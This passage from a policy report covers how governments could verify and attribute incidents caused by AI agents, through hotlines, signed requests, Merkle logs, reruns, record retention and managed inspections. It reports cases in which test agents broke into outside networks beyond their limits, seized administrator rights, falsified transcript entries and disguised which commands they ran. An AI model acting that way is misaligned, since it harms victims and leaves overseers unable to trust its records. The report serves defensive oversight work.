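### Verification bodies that states did not create

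Sceptics of an inspectorate often cite biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them but provides no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American negotiators said it would not give confidence that states were complying and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. The negotiations collapsed, and states have not agreed on a replacement.

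These objections apply readily to AI. A transcript from a defensive security test can look much like one from an attack, just as a vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory. Developers would also resist visits for the same commercial reasons as drug companies. But doing without inspectors has risks too. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded a huge biological weapons programme, which other members had no means of inspecting.

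Computer security provides a closer comparison. In 2016 Microsoft proposed an international body to attribute severe cyber attacks, and in 2017 its president, Brad Smith, called for an independent organisation that would investigate attacks by states and publish the evidence. That year a Microsoft-sponsored report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave a more detailed plan for a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. Its researchers and technical specialists would examine major attacks and publish their findings with a stated level of confidence. RAND wanted to exclude governments from membership so that they could not steer the findings.

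Governments did not create the body Microsoft wanted, and nobody established RAND's consortium. The states best able to attribute attacks often rely on secret intelligence that they do not want to show outsiders, and they like to choose when to accuse another state. They began making joint accusations instead. In February 2018, for instance, Britain, the United States and several allies blamed Russia for NotPetya, a destructive program that had spread from Ukraine to companies around the world.

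This is the sceptics' best evidence, because an AI incident body would need much the same skills and would face many of the same objections. It is weaker evidence about RAND's plan, which did not depend on governments joining. Such a consortium also needed money and victims willing to share their data, and it might have lacked both even if every government had approved.

States do sometimes succeed in creating verification bodies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, with its inspectors, came into force while the biological weapons talks were under way. States may also lose a body after creating it, as happened in Syria because of Russia's vetoes. Two failures do not prove that an AI verification body is impossible, but they suggest that governments should not wait to agree on one before setting up a direct channel.

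### What a channel can and cannot do

A direct channel conveys a government's claim but does not verify it. Suppose that an American company's agent enters a Chinese power company's network, and that China thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. The American government says it was an accident. An honest government would always say so after an accident, but a dishonest one might say the same after an attack. If a dishonest government would claim an accident 80 per cent of the time after an attack that China had discovered, the message should raise China's estimate of an accident only from 50 to about 56 per cent.

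A message that arrives before China has noticed anything deserves more trust, because an attacker seldom wants to reveal an operation that is still secret. If a dishonest government would send such a warning only 10 per cent of the time, the same calculation puts the chance that the warning is honest at about 91 per cent. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a prompt notice, unlike a late one, is some evidence of good faith.

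Prompt notice was rare in 2026, and Australia waited 83 days to hear about the Medicare break-in. The White House cannot pass on a warning it has not received, so Triolo says both governments would first need domestic systems for reporting serious incidents. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious network incidents within an hour. But it designed those rules mainly for organisations reporting incidents on their own networks, and they may not cover a Chinese developer whose agent breaks into a network abroad.

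The channel could still help if the affected state used it first. A Chinese official who saw strange logins from an American cloud firm could ask American officials whether an AI developer's agent had made them. The American officials could ask the few companies likely to be responsible to search their records. "We don't know yet, and we are checking" would be a useful answer for the first few hours, if a fuller one followed.

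A channel between Washington and Beijing does nothing for other countries, and would not have helped Australia in the Medicare case. The nuclear convention on early notification, by contrast, covers every country that may be affected. Governments already have a partial substitute in the UN's directory of official contacts for cyber incidents, which opened in 2024 and which more than 100 states have joined. They could use it for AI incidents without negotiating a treaty, though membership does not oblige them to send a warning.

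Supporters reply that verification can come later, as it did with nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline for 24 years before they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which let each side's inspectors into the other's missile bases. They also agreed that year to set up risk reduction centres, which then carried the notifications the treaty required. This shows that a channel can become part of a verification system, but the inspections owed much to a change of Soviet leader, and the hotline may not have led to them. A similar wait may also be too long for AI, because developers could release many generations of models in 24 years.

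### A record that would show the channel works

Nobody can judge the US–China channel until it has a record of use. Operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline test it every hour, and routine test messages on the US–China channel would at least show that someone answers. The two governments could also publish yearly figures without naming companies or victims. The most informative figures would be the number of notices sent, the time between a developer's discovery and the notice, and how often the receiving state did not already know about the intrusion.

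The receiving state could then check each notice against its own logs. If 20 notices described intrusions and the logs confirmed the time and target of 18, officials would have some reason to believe the next one. They would learn more from the other two if the sender had corrected the mistakes in them without being asked. A notice that embarrassed the sender, for example by admitting that an agent had reached a military network, would be better evidence of its honesty than a dozen notices about minor websites.

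Silence would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing had happened or that nobody had reported it. If journalists or victims kept finding cross-border break-ins that the channel had missed, underreporting would be the more likely explanation. The hardest test will come during a dispute over another issue. The United States restricted China's remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China objected, but the meeting went ahead. If China also answers an urgent message about an AI agent during the next crisis over Taiwan, the channel will have stayed open through a political dispute, unlike the maritime agreement in 2022.

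## Can the records be trusted and traced to a developer?

When a Chinese official asks Washington about a strange login, the answer has to come from an American company's own records. Inspectors, regulators and accident investigators would need the same records. People disagree about who should verify incidents because some trust developers to supply good records voluntarily and others do not. This disagreement is partly about motives and partly about technical problems, some of which engineers already have good methods for solving.

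### Four properties of a record

A record is fully reliable only if it is authentic, unaltered, complete and true when written. It can have any of these properties without the others, so an investigator has to test each one.

| Property | Meaning | How it could fail in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | The record comes from the system and the run that its owner claims | The developer hands over another agent's transcript |
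| Unaltered | The record has not changed since the system wrote it | Someone deletes a line a week later |
| Complete | Nothing relevant is missing | The developer leaves out a second agent that was also at work |
| True when written | The entry matched what happened | The transcript lists a file as unopened although the agent had read it |

Some of the transcripts that OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues contained entries that agents had falsified. A developer can therefore hand over authentic, unaltered records that contain false statements. Cryptography can help a great deal in checking that records are authentic and unaltered, but investigators mostly need records kept by someone other than the developer to test whether they are complete and true.

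### Tracing an action to a developer

Technical attribution usually starts with an internet address. Public registers show which firm controls a block of addresses, so the hospital can quickly learn which cloud firm the login came from. Finding the customer is harder because cloud firms reassign addresses, and many customers may send traffic through one shared address at the same moment. To identify the customer, the firm needs the exact time and the port number, which distinguishes simultaneous connections from the same address. If the hospital's clock was five minutes wrong, the cloud firm could name the wrong customer in good faith.

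The address may also belong to an intermediary. According to Forkast, the agents that edited DseWiki used three cloud services and Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

Account and payment records link a rented machine to a customer. They are good evidence if a developer rented the machine in its own name and paid from a company account, but they are misleading if an intruder took over someone else's account. OpenAI's agents entered computing space that a customer of Modal had rented, and an investigator who traced an attack to that space and stopped there would have accused the customer. The hospital's log has the same weakness, because it shows a valid password and would lead an investigator to the employee it belongs to.

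Sometimes the style of the commands suggests a particular model. If the model's developer has released its weights, anyone can download and run it, so knowing which model was used does not reveal who ran it. The developer would also have no transcript of the run.

Account names are even weaker evidence, because anyone can imitate them. Fortune (2026) reports that roughly half the accounts editing DseWiki had names that referred to OpenAI. The edits almost stopped the day after visits from OpenAI-related addresses, which is better evidence because an imitator would have had to notice the visits and react within a day.

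The most convincing link between an attack and a developer is a detail that the victim and the developer both have and nobody else is likely to know. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hugging Face suspected an AI agent had attacked it but did not know whose. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Simon Willison, describes how the two companies found out. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack without realising that its own agents were involved. Four days later, while investigating a breach of its own systems, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

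OpenAI announced this on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The match was strong evidence because an outsider was unlikely to know which credentials the attackers had taken. But it depended on two American technology companies being in direct contact, and a hospital abroad would not normally know which developer to call.

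### Agent identifiers and signed requests

Attribution would be easier if agents identified themselves. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed agent identifiers and activity logs, partly so that investigators could connect an agent's behaviour to a user's choices. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues developed the idea by proposing digital credentials that would identify the agent and the person who delegated the task, and state what the agent may do. An investigator with such a credential would know who was running the agent as well as who built it.

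Signing requests makes an identifier harder to fake. The developer creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent's software uses the secret key to compute a signature for each request it sends to a website, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the request and that nobody changed it on the way. OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's web requests this way since 2025.

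A valid signature is still not conclusive, because a thief with the secret key could sign requests in the developer's name. The ITU (International Telecommunication Union) lists identity spoofing among the main risks with AI agents. A missing signature proves even less. The agent in the hospital case logged in with a working password over an ordinary connection, and nothing would have required it to sign. Identifiers are therefore most useful for agents that stay within their limits and less useful for escaped agents, which investigators most need to trace.

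### The ITU's focus group

The ITU (2026) announced a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI on 9 July, co-chaired by Debora Comparin and Amir Banifatemi. Biometric Update reports that 54 governments backed it. Focus groups do preparatory work for standards but do not issue them. This one reports to Study Group 17, which writes the ITU's security standards. The study group's work items on AI agents grew from eight to 25 in a year.

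The ITU's terms of reference allow the group to study what a record of delegated authority should contain and whether X.509, the certificate format that secure websites use, could work for agents. The group may also examine what audit trails human oversight requires and how identities can work across borders. For investigators, the most useful result would be a common format that connects an agent to its operator and to a log of its actions. Any affected state could then ask for the same record, whichever country the developer was in.

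The terms exclude AI governance and the protocols that agents use. Even a complete standard could only define what evidence an agent must leave. As Biometric Update points out, governments would still have to decide who must follow the standard, who inspects them and what penalties apply.

The group planned to hold its first meeting at UNESCO in Paris on 30 November and 1 December, according to Secure Identity Alliance's *SAVE THE DATE! Paris Week 2026*, and its second in Geneva in January 2027. The Next Web (2026) calls a focus group "a slow instrument" and expects companies to set their own standards in the meantime. OpenAI's signed requests suggest this has already begun.

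### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect later changes without holding a copy of the records. Suppose that the developer's agents write about a billion records in a week. The log would work as follows:

1. The logging system computes a hash of each record as soon as the agent acts. A hash is a short string, typically 32 bytes, that a standard formula produces from a file of any length. Changing one character in the record produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same one.
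2. The system joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It pairs the results and repeats the process until only one hash, called the root, remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle.
3. The developer lodges the root with an outsider, such as a regulator or a timestamping service, which notes when it arrived. The outsider does not see the records.
4. When an investigator later asks for one record, the developer supplies it with the few other hashes needed to recalculate the root. The investigator does the calculation and compares the result with the root that the outsider holds.

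With eight records, the investigator needs three extra hashes to check record 3: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. Each time the log doubles in size, the investigator needs one more hash, so 30 are enough to check one record among about a billion. At 32 bytes each, those 30 hashes take up 960 bytes, about as much as a long paragraph of text. If the developer had instead lodged a single hash computed directly from the whole log, the investigator would need all billion records, including those that the developer had good reason to keep private.

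If the roots match, the record has not changed since the developer lodged the root. The record could still be false, because the system hashes false entries the same way as true ones. The log could also be incomplete, because an action that the system never recorded has no hash. If the developer deletes a record after lodging the root, the outsider can tell that a record is missing, because the developer can no longer produce the one that belongs at that place in the tree. But nobody can recover a record from its hash, so the developer must also have a duty to keep the records.

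The timing of the lodging matters. If OpenAI had lodged a root within an hour of the Medicare break-in on 19 June, Australian officials could have confirmed in September that the transcript was still the original. Lodging a root only when OpenAI found the break-in could have left the transcript unprotected for weeks.

Merkle trees are a well-established technology. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that protects the certificates of secure websites, already uses them for billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). That paper, which proposes similar logs for AI agents, also cites an earlier finding that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

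*NovaFabric* (2026) applies the same tools to an agent's whole session, which its software signs, timestamps and enters in a Merkle log. It draws on older methods, including a design by the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey that prevents an intruder who takes over a computer from secretly changing entries it had already logged. This protection is relevant because OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the system that held their message board. It does not cover entries that a computer writes after a takeover.

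Someone outside the developer needs to hold the root. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which tests a way of recording decisions about AI systems, calls its own software "a local evidence mechanism" because it has no public service or independent witness. A developer that keeps its own roots has much the same limitation. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring audit trails on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, which would avoid relying on a single outsider. Two regulators in different countries could achieve the same thing more simply by each holding the root and comparing their copies.

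### Comparing the developer's log with the victim's

Investigators can best test whether the developer's records are complete and true by comparing them with a log that the developer does not control. They first have to correct for differences between the clocks. In the hospital case, the developer's log records the last command at 06:08 and the hospital's log records the failure at 06:10. If 40 earlier commands appeared in both logs, each timed five minutes later in the hospital's, the hospital's clock would be five minutes ahead of the developer's. The failure would then have happened at 06:05 by the developer's clock, three minutes before the last command. That command could not have caused the failure, although an earlier one still could have.

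The Hugging Face case allows a rough comparison of this kind. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face recovered 17,613 of the attackers' actions and found that the attackers entered its production systems on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues, working from OpenAI's records, date the start of the attack to the same day. The match is reassuring, but because it is only to the nearest day, it could hide many smaller differences.

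Hugging Face also had to correct its wording about how long the attack lasted. The whole campaign took about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. An investigator who compared one company's figure for the campaign with the other's figure for the intrusion would have wrongly concluded that the two accounts conflicted.

If a log is too long to check in full, investigators can check a random sample. Suppose the hospital's log contains 20,000 events from the agent's machine, and an investigator picks 100 at random and finds all of them in the developer's records. If 3 per cent of the events in the log were missing from those records, the chance of finding all 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The investigator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of the events in this log are missing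 from the developer's records.

Three per cent of 20,000 events is 600, and any one of them could be the copying of patient files. The investigator would need close to 3,000 matches without a failure to reduce the limit to 0.1 per cent, or 20 events. A computer can compare all 20,000 if both logs use the same format, so sampling is most useful for events that a person has to interpret.

The result applies only to the log the investigator sampled, not to hospital systems that kept no log or to anything the agent did to other victims. The investigator must choose the sample, because a developer could choose one that avoids the gaps.

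An investigator can test whether the developer's records are complete by checking them for events in the hospital's log. To test the hospital's log, the investigator would choose commands from the transcript and look for them in that log. Neither check can find an action that is missing from both logs, but the cloud firm's traffic records could show a large transfer that neither side recorded.

An investigator cannot check the agent's written reasoning in this way, because the victim's log contains only what the agent did.

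### Running the agent again

Investigators can rerun an agent from the same starting point to find out why it acted as it did. A different result would not prove that the original transcript was false, because most models generate each word partly at random. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the exact model version, the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices) and the temperature (the setting that controls how random those choices are).

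Even with these settings, the results may differ. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, turned off the deliberate randomness in a model, gave it the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in groups of varying size, and the group's size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, after which the answers diverge. When the researchers rewrote the software so that group size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

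An agent's surroundings are harder to reproduce. A web page may have changed since the incident, or the hospital may have replaced its passwords. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to record each tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping basket, before, during and after the agent uses it. The attack on Hugging Face would be especially hard to rerun because so many agents were reacting to each other's messages.

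Investigators should therefore repeat a run many times and report how often the behaviour occurs. If the hospital agent leaves the practice network in 30 of 200 runs, it probably has a tendency to do so. If it doesn't leave in any of the 200 runs, the true rate under those conditions is probably below 1.5 per cent, by the same reasoning as in the sampling example. That would not clear the developer, because even a rare behaviour can occur many times when many agents are running. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test. Agents that misbehave in one run out of 1,000 would do so about 20 times in 20,000 runs.

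Investigators may also need to know whether the model that the developer names really produced the text in the transcript. Methods for checking this are called verifiable inference. One such method, TOPLOC, which researchers at the company Prime Intellect published in 2025, stores a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the same model processes the text again and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences. In the researchers' tests, it detected every change they made to the model, the prompt or the precision of the calculations.

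*NovaFabric* notes that cryptographers can also prove a model's test results without revealing its weights, but these proofs do not record what an agent did. For large models, they also take far more computing power than running the model. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about the computations in each other's data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. An incident investigator has an easier task because only one run, or a few hundred, must be checked. Whoever checks them would still need access to the model, probably in a secure room on the developer's premises.

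### Which records developers should have to keep

None of these methods works if the records no longer exist. *Visibility into AI Agents* mentions a Google service that kept logs for only 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic offer some approved customers agreements to store no data by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases, and suggest strict limits on who qualifies for such agreements. They also suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

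Since January 2023, China has required providers of deepfake services to preserve records of illegal or harmful content, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Those rules concern what a system generates, so they would probably not cover an agent that hacked into a hospital's systems.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that developers should keep their records for more than six months. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare break-in, and Anthropic took about two months to find its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that the edits to DseWiki began in May but researchers did not discover them until late August. Keeping records for 30 days would have been too short in all three cases. Six months would have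 been long enough to discover the incidents, but would have left little time for a foreign government's request for the records, which can take ten months through mutual legal assistance.

Five duties would put GovAI's call for preservation rules into practice and settle most disputes about the records:

- Developers keep the full transcript of every agent run that could reach outside systems, including tests, for at least a year. It includes the exact time of each action, the model version and the settings.
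- Developers lodge a Merkle root with an outside body every hour.
- Developers stop deleting relevant records as soon as they or an affected state suspect an incident, and keep a secure copy of the model.
- Cloud firms keep records for a year of which customer used each address and port, and when.
- Hospitals, government agencies and other operators of important services keep their own access logs for a year.

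With these records, an investigator could usually trace an action to one agent and show that nobody had changed the transcript since the hour the agent acted. The parties could still argue about entries that were false from the start and about actions that nobody logged. The victim's log would settle some of those arguments, but only if it was well kept.

Developers may object to the cost, but the expense of searching the records is not a good reason to delete them. Large cloud firms charge roughly $1 per terabyte a month for their cheapest archive storage. At that price, keeping OpenAI's 50 petabytes of material for a year would cost about $600,000, little more than the company was spending on each day of its search.

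Privacy is a more serious objection, because a year of customers' transcripts would contain a lot of personal information that a thief could steal. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by applying the longest retention period to developers' own tests, which should contain much less customer data. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were both in testing, as Biometric Update notes, so a rule limited to tests would have covered both.

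## Can inspectors see enough without taking secrets?

A year of full transcripts would help investigators but would also interest competitors, thieves and rival states. A transcript from a hacking test can show which attacks a model tried, which ones worked and which software flaws are still open. Competitors could use the model's written reasoning to train their own models. Anyone who copies the weights has the model itself, and the training data shows how the company made it. As a precaution, OpenAI even removed part of one agent's self-chosen name from the public report by Wijk and colleagues.

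The victim has secrets too. The hospital's logs record who attended which clinic and may reveal unfixed flaws in its network. State C may therefore object to American investigators reading those logs, for much the same reasons the developer objects to foreigners reading its transcripts.

### Transparency and security

Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which a state may become less safe by revealing evidence that it is keeping an agreement. The severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much unrelated information an inspection would reveal, and how much the other side already knows from its own intelligence work. Saddam Hussein, for example, obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared foreign powers would learn about the security services that protected him. A check that revealed only whether a state had complied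 might involve no trade-off. Harack and colleagues concentrate on states, but they expect methods good enough for armies and intelligence agencies would usually protect companies and individuals as well.

After an agent incident, how much a developer gives away depends on what inspectors ask. It reveals little by confirming a login that the hospital has already recorded, but much more by explaining why the agent left the practice network, because that explanation involves the agent's instructions, reasoning and training.

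Claims that an agent did not do something require the widest access to verify. To support a claim that the agent opened no patient records, the developer has to let someone examine everything the agent did, including work unrelated to the hospital. This is also the claim an affected state is most anxious to have checked.

### How managed access works

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out how a state can admit inspectors while protecting unrelated secrets:

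1. The accusing state marks the site's perimeter on a map. The line must run at least 10 metres outside any building and must not cut through existing security fences.
2. The inspected state may propose a different perimeter within 24 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, but it must enclose the whole area requested. The inspectors must reach the site within 36 hours. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours later, the inspected state's line becomes final. These two periods add up to the 108-hour limit for letting inspectors in.
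3. Staff brief the inspectors and point out anything they consider sensitive and unrelated. The inspectors then write a plan of what they want to see.
4. The two sides negotiate access to each place. The state must allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitution permits, and the inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods likely to work.
5. The state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit laboratory tests to whether a listed chemical is present.
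6. Instead of opening every building or room, the state may let the inspectors choose a certain number of them.
7. Wherever the state gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

Choosing rooms at random is better for detecting widespread cheating than for finding a single hidden object. Suppose inspectors may enter 10 of a building's 40 rooms. If four rooms contain evidence, the inspectors have a 70 per cent chance of entering at least one of them. If only one room does, the chance is 25 per cent.

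The Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to offer an alternative is the provision most worth copying for AI incidents. A developer that refused to show a transcript would have to suggest another way of answering the question, such as an agreed search of it. Other provisions would need changing. An AI investigator needs access to the site's computers, which a chemical inspector can often do without. The convention also keeps nationals of the accusing and accused states off the team. If the developer were American, this rule would probably exclude many of the people best qualified to investigate.

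Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have a legal duty to protect what they learn. The convention's annex on confidential information is as binding as its main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. This did not fully reassure the United States, where a 1998 law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives no right to refuse. The United States would probably want the same exception for its AI developers. The rules also remain untested on an unwilling state.

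### Information barriers

Inspectors have to measure a sealed container to confirm that it holds part of a nuclear warhead, but the measurements could help them build one. An information barrier takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed criterion and shows only whether the object passes. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes a barrier that the two countries began developing in 2007.

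Their device measured the energies of gamma rays from the container, which differ between radioactive materials. It showed a green light if the declared material was present, or a red light if there was none or too little, and then deleted the data. Because inspectors saw only a coloured light, both sides had to trust the device. The two countries therefore designed it together and used ordinary electronic components in separate modules. Inspectors could ask the host to swap modules before use and check them for unauthorised changes.

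In June 2009 the two countries tested the device during a mock dismantlement of a nuclear bomb. Norway played the nuclear power, Britain played the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The light was green all four times. The inspectors also marked seals with random patterns of glitter and photographed them, so they would notice if the hosts replaced one.

The inspectors were highly confident that they had followed the same object through the whole process, but they could not confirm that it was the declared bomb to begin with. This is known as the initialization problem. Searching a transcript has a similar limit, because the developer may have supplied the wrong one. On this point AI investigators are better placed than the nuclear inspectors were, because they can compare the transcript's commands with the victim's log.

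An exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010 went less well, according to Norway and the United Kingdom in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). The British team, now the hosts, had instructions to put security first and to help only when asked. They withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the container was made. The Norwegian inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the facility. They could not plan how to use the detector, because they did not know whether the hosts could fool it.

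The organisers wanted to explore the effects of tight security, so the poor result is not surprising. But Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that ad hoc visits are unlikely to be very useful, because a cautious host may restrict them heavily. That is a serious problem for incident investigations, which nobody can schedule in advance. Governments and developers could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on the room, the software, the secrecy rules and the staff who would answer questions.

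They would need to start early. The two countries tested their device on real plutonium in 2012 and improved its accuracy, but they still described it as a research tool in 2015, eight years after they began.

### Four ways to examine an agent's records

Investigators could read transcripts in a closed room, or a neutral party could run agreed queries on them. The parties could also run approved analysis on hardware that hides the data from everyone, or the developer could mathematically prove claims about its records without revealing them.

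| Method | Questions it can help to answer | What the parties must trust | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | All six, and especially why the incident happened | The readers' discretion, and the developer to show everything | In use, by invitation |
| Agreed queries | Whether the event occurred, which agent did it and how many files it copied | The neutral party and the wording of the query | Possible on a small scale, but no international centre exists |
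| Secure hardware | Whether the event occurred, which agent did it, how many files it copied and, through reruns, whether a fix works | The chip maker, the program and the machine's physical security | On sale, but with no known use in an incident |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether one exact claim about a transcript is true | The mathematics, the software and the wording of the claim | Still at the research stage for this purpose |

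Wijk and colleagues in effect worked in a reading room at OpenAI. The 2009 nuclear exercise offers one way to organise such a room. The hosts searched the inspectors, lent them numbered notepads and checked their notes when they left. The inspectors also had an office in a less secure area, where they could use their own software. Reading gives investigators the best chance of noticing something unexpected. But it is slow, and investigators who later join a competitor will still remember what they read. A developer will therefore want a say in choosing the investigators, which may make the affected state trust those investigators less.

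A neutral party can hold the full data, run queries that both sides have agreed on, and pass on only the answers. The Decoder reported that METR wants to run classifiers over training data. If a neutral party ran them, investigators could learn, without seeing the data, how often agents had tried to break out during training. Courts already appoint neutral specialists to search companies' computers in lawsuits, so a developer and a hospital could make a similar arrangement now.

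Rival states would find it harder to agree on a neutral party. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that the states would build, check and guard together. The developer would first produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string that can be used to detect later changes to the data but doesn't reveal it. The centre would check the data against the commitment, run the inspecting state's tests and release only the results. The inspecting state could keep its tests secret too, which would make it harder for the developer to prepare for them. Nobody has built such a centre, and Harack and colleagues say research is still needed to plan one.

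Secure hardware could reduce the need for a neutral party. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer where even the operating system cannot read the data, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. The investigator sends the machine a random number. The chip computes a hash of the program it has loaded, then uses a key that traces back to the manufacturer to sign both the hash and the number. The investigator can then check that the machine has loaded the agreed program and that the reply is new. After that, the developer and the hospital can send encrypted data to the machine, which releases only the agreed answer. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using such hardware to audit models without exposing them or the test data. Investigators could use the same approach to check whether a repaired agent still leaves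 its practice network.

*Attestable Audits* cites an attack called BadRAM, which defeated this protection on AMD chips. Researchers used about $10 worth of equipment to make a memory module misreport its size. AMD issued a fix, but in 2025 other researchers broke newer protections from Intel and AMD with equipment costing less than $1,000. Attacks like these generally require physical access to the machine, so it should be in a building that the developer does not control.

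*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon sell protected computing but do not offer it through their main services for running AI models. Most agents' records will therefore come from ordinary machines. Secure hardware can analyse those records later, but it cannot show that they were true when the agent's software wrote them.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind inspector holds two balls that look identical to her, and a developer claims that they are different colours. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the developer could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, she can be almost certain that the colours differ,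 but she still does not know what they are.

Modern versions replace the repeated questions with one short file that anyone can check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) says such proofs give strong guarantees about the integrity of a computation. Blockchain companies use them to check large batches of transactions, but nobody appears to have published such a proof about the logs of an AI incident.

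### Checking that no personal records were read

Suppose the developer in the hospital case claims that its agent read no patient records. The hospital will not give the developer the names of its 60,000 patients, and the developer will not give the hospital its transcripts.

Using secure hardware, they could check the claim as follows:

1. The two sides agree that the agent "read" a record if any of its contents reached the agent's machine.
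2. The developer loads the transcripts of every agent it ran that night, and the program checks them against the root that the developer lodged at the time.
3. The hospital loads its patient list and access log, and the cloud firm loads its traffic records.
4. The program searches the transcripts for the 60,000 names and record numbers. It also looks for entries in the hospital's log that match no transcript, and for traffic that the transcripts do not explain.
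5. The program releases only three numbers: the patients found, the unmatched log entries and the amount of unexplained traffic.

Suppose the program finds no patients and no unmatched entries, but leaves the same 0.1 gigabytes of traffic unexplained as the earlier comparison. If network addressing and repeated packets account for 0.08 gigabytes, the other 0.02 could hold 10,000 records of two kilobytes each. The investigators could report that they found no sign that the agent read any patient records, but could not rule out that it copied up to 10,000. A device with only a green and a red light could not show this uncertainty, so an information barrier for AI incidents needs a third answer, "cannot tell".

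With a cryptographic proof, the developer would not need to put its transcripts into a shared machine. It could not search them for patients' names, because it does not have the names, but the two sides might agree to search for the format of the hospital's record numbers, such as an H followed by seven digits. The developer would then prove that no transcript entry under the lodged root contained that pattern. The hospital could check the proof on an ordinary computer, without trusting a chip maker, and could publish it.

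In this case, the proof would be weaker evidence than the three numbers. It would not cover an agent whose transcript was missing from the log, and it would not explain the remaining traffic. Including the hospital's log would require a more complex method that computes a joint answer while each side keeps its data hidden. The secure hardware is therefore better for the main check, and the proof would be useful if the developer later wanted to confirm one exact point in public.

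### What a narrow query misses

A search for names or record numbers would find nothing if the agent had compressed the files before copying them. Only the traffic total would suggest that something was missing. A query finds only what someone thought to look for, and early in an investigation people often misunderstand what they are looking at.

Wijk and colleagues first thought that "PHASEONE", a term the agents used on their message board, meant a stage in a joint project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually belonging to one that had organised much of the work. If they had only run a query counting messages about "phase one", the count would have been accurate, but they would have misunderstood what the messages were about. The agents had also found a way to run one command while appearing to run another, so a query that counted commands in the transcripts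 would have counted some that never ran.

Investigators should therefore do some open-ended reading before they settle on queries. If they read 60 randomly chosen transcripts in full from a set of 1,300, they have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 5 per cent of the set. But they have less than a 5 per cent chance of picking the one transcript in which an agent copied the patient files, so they also need to search the whole set. Cross-checking several sources, as Krawec recommends, would also expose some badly worded searches.

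Investigators could also ask follow-up questions, but each answer reveals a little more. Ten yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from 1,024, so a series of harmless-looking questions could reveal a secret such as the size of a model. Norway and the United Kingdom noticed the same risk in 2009 and suggested that hosts might agree to requests only "in principle" until they had seen them all. But investigators of an incident cannot list all their questions at the start, so a reasonable compromise would be to allow a fixed number of questions, with a neutral referee to approve extra ones.

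### What trial inspections would show

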